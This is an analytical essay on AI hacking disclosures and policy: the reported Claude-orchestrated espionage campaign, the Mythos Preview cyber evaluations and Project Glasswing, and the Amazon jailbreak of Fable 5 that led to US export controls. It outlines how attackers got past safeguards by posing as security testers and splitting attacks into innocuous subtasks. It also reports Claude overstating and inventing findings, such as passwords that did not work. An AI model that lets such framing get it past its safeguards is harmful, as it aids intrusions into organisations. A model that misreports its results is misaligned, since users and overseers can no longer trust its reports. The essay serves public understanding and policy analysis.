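OpenAI told nobody outside the company about the Tumbler Ridge account until after the attack. Anthropic, by contrast, has made public announcements about AI hacking. In November 2025 it announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude models to break into organizations. In April 2026 it announced a new model that it considered too good at hacking to release. In both cases Anthropic held most of the evidence and had a commercial interest in how people reacted.

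### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Their software passed these tasks to several copies of Claude and collected the results.

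Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much Claude added to what the attackers could already do. People chose the targets and built the system, mostly from widely available hacking tools, and nobody knows how many of the intrusions they would have managed without Claude.

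Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report names no victims and contains no network addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces that would help security teams look for the same intruders. These omissions are a serious weakness in a document meant to help other defenders, and they left outsiders unable to check the estimate or the attribution to China. Anthropic said it had privately notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organizations. Those warnings were probably more useful to their recipients than the public report.

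The announcement did not noticeably change White House policy. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the Trump administration as staunchly pro-innovation until the following April.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company gave the model a program's source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. The paper reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand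 runs that searched OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

A flaw becomes much more dangerous once somebody has an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to write an exploit overnight and had one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Mythos's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for withholding it from general release. They were most worried that it could combine exploits into complete attacks.

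Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the alternative to general release. The company gave its launch partners early access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The twelve listed partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

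Glasswing resembled coordinated disclosure, but it covered a new AI ability as well as individual flaws. Patching those flaws couldn't stop other companies from training similar models, so the partners had a head start of unknown length.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their claims were hard to verify. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They instead published cryptographic hashes of the documents containing those details. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers could then confirm that the company had the document in April. This was more than Anthropic had offered in November, but readers still had to wait.

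### What outside tests found

Governments wanted independent verification, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, got early access to Mythos and could compare it with earlier systems because it had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting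 off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

Mythos's lead over other models was much smaller on isolated tasks than in long attacks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos solved more than 85% of the institute's apprentice-level exercises, but that GPT-5.4 and other leading models performed about as well.

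A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten.

The institute had found rapid progress in AI hacking well before Mythos. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. So Anthropic was right that hacking ability had jumped, but its models were not the only ones improving so quickly.

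The record on the flaws themselves is more mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 22, 2026 reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase, but the fixes are useful either way.

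Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had outside security firms check many of the results. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws. Garrity wrote the analysis for VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
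|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, April | 198 reports | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% |
| Mostly outside security firms, by May 22 | 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical | 90.6% were real flaws; 62.4% were high or critical |
| Software maintainers, in Garrity's analysis | Ledger entries rated by both Claude and a maintainer | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% that way |

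The samples differ, but the later checks suggest that the model finds real flaws and often exaggerates their severity. The early agreement of 89% predicted the later results poorly.

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. He also questioned the company's claim that over 91% of checked findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That comparison proves little, because withdrawn findings made up about 9% of the ledger and most of the rest were still waiting for a fix.

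### The response of banks and governments

Officials had been warning banks about AI for almost two years. CryptoSlate's timeline begins with a US Treasury conference in June 2024 and includes a November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body. In February 2026 the Treasury started a program with industry on AI and cybersecurity.

Mythos made AI hacking an urgent concern. Anthropic had briefed US officials before the announcement, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned banks that such models posed a risk to the whole financial system, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response largely because of this risk. Foreign governments and businesses pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos to secure their own software.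 The Al Habtoor Research Centre gives a second-hand account of Vice President JD Vance telling technology executives that attackers could use such models to cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants.

By May 20, six weeks after the announcement, the White House had an executive order ready and invited AI executives to a signing the next day. It canceled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

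Trump signed a revised order on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the final version lets the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins by directing agencies to strengthen their own networks and help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also gives the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can check reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs.

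The order creates a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose trusted partners, who receive the model before general release. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Another section directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes that involve hacking with AI.

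The order does not mention Mythos, but there is good evidence that Mythos prompted it. Commentators on CyberWire's podcast *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026) called the model the simple explanation for the administration's change of direction, and The Week's *AI* listed it first among three causes. The order's content is better evidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the clearinghouse resembled Project Glasswing. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's role after Mythos may explain why the Treasury, an odd choice for a cybersecurity project, was to run the clearinghouse.

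Mythos was one of several influences on the order. The order built on an existing agreement between the Commerce Department and leading labs to test models before release. In May, more than 60 of Trump's political allies had also urged him to make testing mandatory. As Kingdon would expect, Mythos added urgency to a worry that officials already had.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Its purpose fits the problem Glasswing exposed, which is that people now struggle to check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. But experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted it could cope. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said the center that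 handles its reports had too few analysts, and that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, wanted the government to restaff its existing cybersecurity agency instead.

The framework for testing models is harder to assess. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized it in early August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) states that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, once their developers have released them. Such models are hard to monitor because users can run them on their own computers.

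### Whether the warnings were marketing

Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that it was frightening officials into writing rules that favored it. Herrera and Nolan, who quote the remark, show that he made it before either hacking announcement, so he was objecting to the company's general support for regulation.

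The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He argued that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims so often that people wrongly believed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Such repetition drives the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

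Anthropic had much to gain from these announcements. In its November report, it argued that the abilities behind the attacks made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". The Glasswing announcement listed the price participants would pay for Mythos after their free credits ran out. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", a policy that would benefit an American AI company.

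The warnings may still be true. The British tests support the central claim about long attacks. They don't settle Schneier's point about finding flaws, and Anthropic itself wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of them. Anthropic's publicity exceeded the evidence most in its severity ratings. But the company also didn't release Mythos to everyone in April, as one interested only in sales might have done.

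The policies that followed lend less support to the charge of regulatory capture. The June order's voluntary terms put little burden on Anthropic's competitors, and Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. These outcomes are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company can fail to get the rules it wants. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried more about the government's motives and called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction".

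Saying nothing would also have been risky, because other developers were close behind. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). By August, even cheaper, mid-range models had become dramatically better at hacking (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). Defenders had little time to spare. In March, the security firm Mandiant had found that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

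However, Anthropic could have given its partners early access without a public announcement, and Mozilla could have fixed the same 271 flaws. The argument for publicity is that it could help organizations outside the program. They could not use Mythos, but they could install updates faster and search their code with other models, and Anthropic says that many did. Publicity was less helpful to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

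## Amazon's jailbreak report and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, while Claude Fable 5 was released to the general public with safeguards meant to block the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. By Friday night both versions were offline everywhere, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and the US government responded with export controls.

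Anthropic had expected people to attack those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours red-teaming them. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic also warned at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

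Many early users complained that Fable refused too much. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, who drew on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved.

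On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

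A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no details of the threat.

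In calls with officials that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were not persuaded. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw Fable, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Politico.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that President Trump then had Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick call Amodei to say a letter imposing export controls was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. When Amodei called back and said it meant Anthropic couldn't keep the model available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported this exchange, which blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

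### What Amazon's researchers showed

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got similar information from it another way. Anthropic says that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

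Fable's safeguards were inconsistent because they blocked a task in one form and allowed it in another. But the researchers already knew about every flaw in the test, so they did not show that Fable would find unknown flaws for an attacker. They also did not get it to combine several flaws into a complete attack, the ability that had worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable had found. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. By this measure, the bypass gave an attacker no capability that weaker models didn't already offer.

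Moussouris went further and denied that it was a jailbreak at all. In Ma (2026), *It’s not a jailbreak*, she describes the results as "capabilities defenders need". Programmers have to find flaws in software before they can repair them, and then check that the repairs work. The technique was still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because it got Fable to do something its safeguards were supposed to stop. Anthropic later classed it as a minor one. Moussouris's stronger point is that the safeguard had been blocking useful and mostly harmless work.

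Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so she was not fully independent, but she has relevant experience. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

That Sunday, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and by Monday about 100 had signed. The letter, organized by security executive Alex Stamos, argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The signatories' experience with other models supports that general claim. Their signatures are weaker evidence about Amazon's report, which Moussouris acknowledged her colleagues had not read.

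The government had a reasonable answer to the comparison with weaker models. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A bypass that is harmless on a weak model could be dangerous on a strong one. Amazon's researchers tested with flaws that even weak models could find, so their results could not show what the same technique would get from Fable on harder code.

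Mowshowitz, who considered the order absurd, proposed an experiment that could settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. They would then use Amazon's technique to try to attack it with Fable, and compare the results with the weaker models' attempts. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

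### The government's account

On June 13, Trump adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to jailbreak the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026), and the administration then "reluctantly" issued the order.

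Sacks said he believed this after conversations with people inside and outside government, according to the text in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), so he was passing on other people's accounts. Officials who spoke to Politico gave a slightly different account, in which Amodei asked for time and information and made no commitment. To officials who wanted Fable offline that afternoon, this amounted to a refusal, but it does not show that Amodei refused to fix the problem. Few companies could have retrained a classifier in 90 minutes.

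Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, writing that it had promoted Mythos as a dangerous "cyberweapon" and now claimed that a jailbreak of it was not serious. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials had reason to worry when someone bypassed those safeguards. The accusation is weaker if the jailbreak produced only what less capable models could also produce.

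Several other points remain in dispute, partly because much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) collected many of the early accounts, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) added more from inside the administration.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government approve Fable's release? | Anthropic says it had explicit approval (Axios) | A source close to the company says officials knew of the plan and did not object (Axios) |
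| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials talked to the company for hours from early Friday (Axios) | Anthropic had no warning of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline (Nolan) |
| Why did Amazon test Fable? | The government asked for its feedback (Politico, in Nolan) | Amazon regularly tests software that runs on its systems (*Wired*, in Mowshowitz) |
| What did Jassy tell officials? | He described the Fable jailbreak and wider worries (Herrera and Nolan) | He raised broader concerns, not ones focused on Anthropic (Financial Times, in Mowshowitz) |
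| Had a Chinese group used the jailbreak? | The government suspected so (Semafor, in Nolan) | Officials never raised Chinese access in the jailbreak talks, Anthropic says (Tom's Hardware) |

The suspicion about China probably arose from an older incident. Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that people had confused the jailbreak with a brief episode weeks earlier. Nobody has published evidence that a Chinese group used Amazon's technique.

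The accounts of approval may be easier to reconcile. Officials who tested Fable and raised no objection could say they had never formally approved it, while Anthropic could reasonably take the lack of objection as permission. Anthropic did release the model knowing a jailbreak was possible, as an administration official complained, but it had publicly acknowledged that possibility at launch.

### The letter and its legal basis

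Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

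The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or giving any foreign national access to them. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of a doctrine called "deemed exports". When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat that as an export to the person's home country. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed the same permission as a customer in Toronto. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it could comply only by shutting out everyone,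 including the Americans whom the order did not restrict.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Separate regulations let BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes no finding that the models had reached such services. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies under the 2018 law.

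Lawyers mainly object that a person who uses an AI model over the internet has not received an export. The user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, never leave those computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS took this view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

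The government could answer that access is sometimes enough to copy a model's abilities. In a process called distillation, a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on deemed exports exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can laboriously work backward from it to something like the original code. If that possibility does not make a program controlled technology, the possibility of distillation probably does not either.

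The same essay discusses another route, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Each answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something already under export control. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such information.

The letter's worldwide scope is a separate problem, because the military intelligence rules apply to particular countries and the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to control access by people everywhere.

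Four members of Congress from both parties objected to the process. In a June 18 letter, they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the 2018 act's requirements for interagency review and public notice (Members of Congress, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had given Anthropic its evidence and a chance to fix the problem before acting.

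Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He confirmed that the controls had not gone through interagency review and said that letters of this kind did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). He told the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department office, which tests AI models. His answer about review covers letters under the regulations but does not clearly settle what the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

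Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free speech concern, because courts have treated published code as protected speech. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic itself negotiated instead of going to court, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The government therefore got what it wanted without first having to defend its reading of the law.

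Despite these objections, officials need not wait for a new statute whenever a model looks dangerous. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. The Commerce Department had no such process for AI models, so it stretched a power that it could use within hours. Just Security noted that unless the government accepts broader AI safety rules, it may have little choice but to issue private orders to individual companies.

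### Whether Amazon's report caused the order

Amazon's report almost certainly determined when the government acted. Officials had let the launch go ahead on June 9, and they imposed the controls about a day after Jassy's call. But the bypass was narrow and involved flaws that other models could also find, so it does not easily explain such a sweeping response.

The administration already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had asked for a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

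Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls, but another official told Axios that some people had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. "They screwed us," the official said. According to Kahn, another source complained that Anthropic had asked Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", to review the report. These remarks suggest that some officials judged Anthropic's technical arguments partly by who was making them, but do not prove that officials acted out of revenge.

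A dispute over access to Mythos was closer to the order's subject. Officials had approved a list from Anthropic of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that it planned to give access to the model. Anthropic later told them that the list had grown by about 50. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off one telecommunications firm once the government asked. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

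The Washington Post, which revealed much of this, also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautioned that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. The Post disclosed this connection, but its story relied on unnamed sources and made Amazon's warning look less important. Its account of the NSA's role still needs confirmation from other sources.

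The letter gives some support to that account. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who had little need for a jailbreak. The stated danger was that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. A jailbreak of a public model could contribute to that danger, but so could giving Mythos to the wrong foreign company. If officials had worried only about Amazon's technique, they could have restricted Fable and let the Glasswing partners keep using Mythos.

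There is also evidence that the jailbreak was more than an excuse. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would have been strange if they were determined to impose export controls. The later negotiations focused on technical fixes, which government specialists tested. A government interested only in punishing Anthropic could have asked for something unrelated, such as concessions in the Pentagon dispute.

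Most likely, Amazon's report triggered the order, and older disputes made officials readier to impose a severe one. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows if the NSA already had export controls in mind. Officials also acted with the haste that Kuran and Sunstein would predict. They consulted the NSA, but they acted before anyone had published a comparison with other models or agreed on how serious the bypass was.

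Amazon's position probably made its warning more persuasive. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a scandal, unlike Muddy Waters, which stood to gain from one at St. Jude in 2016. Jassy could also reach the Treasury secretary in a day. Neither fact made the technical finding more serious. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

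### What ended the standoff

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The next day they explained the company's safeguards to specialists from the Commerce Department and Cairncross's office. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Nothing had been resolved by Wednesday, when Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France.

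A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and told the company to make further changes. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved as the discussions grew more technical, because he could go through the model's behavior under stress in detail with government specialists.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable's restrictions in place. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. Fable became publicly available again on July 1. Mythos was at first still limited to approved American organizations while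 Anthropic negotiated over access for its other partners.

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it does, Fable notifies users and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. In a very small share of cases, Fable may still answer, but Anthropic says the information is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

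The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and does not measure how well the classifier handles other jailbreaks or how often it stops real attackers. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order, though they could still have wanted Anthropic to close this gap.

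The fix also made Fable less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would wrongly flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but did not publish how many. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that trying to do so would weaken the model.

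Anthropic had accepted a similar tradeoff before the launch by giving Fable what it calls a safety margin. If a classifier started blocking requests exactly where real danger begins, any small mistake would let something harmful through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much wider for Fable than for any previous model.

Safeguards with a safety margin block some tasks that are very unlikely to cause harm. A wider margin makes dangerous mistakes less likely, but it also gives researchers more harmless behavior to unlock and report as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unlocked only tasks inside the margin. Officials who hear only that somebody got past the safeguards cannot tell a minor breach from a serious one, so Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a shared scale for rating the severity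 of jailbreaks.

Anthropic can also narrow a safety margin when it blocks too much. In a later update, the company said it had retrained Fable's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions than at launch, while still generally blocking harmful and dual-use research.

The political settlement depended on Anthropic's promises about its future conduct. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

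Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised designated agencies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, so that government testers could try to break them before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research. It presented some of these commitments as extensions of nearly two years of cooperation, so the standoff did not produce all of them.

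Lutnick described the result differently, writing on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The published terms do not define "alignment", which could mean little more than closing the security gap or could cover much more than preventing cyberattacks.

### Effects on later releases and on reporting

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, the same day Mythos partly returned. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI gave the model only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, but a week later the wider release was still on hold while the company had daily technical talks with officials.

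The June 2 executive order provided for voluntary reviews, so GPT-5.6 would probably have had some kind of early review even without the Fable dispute. But after June 12, companies had good reason to doubt that they could safely decline one. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

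One person familiar with the events called this a "de-facto licensing regime". The description fits in that a company now needs the government's goodwill to release a very powerful model, but a formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Developers had none of these in June, and the testing framework that officials finalized in August remained secret. Developers still had to guess how serious a jailbreak would need to be before the government intervened.

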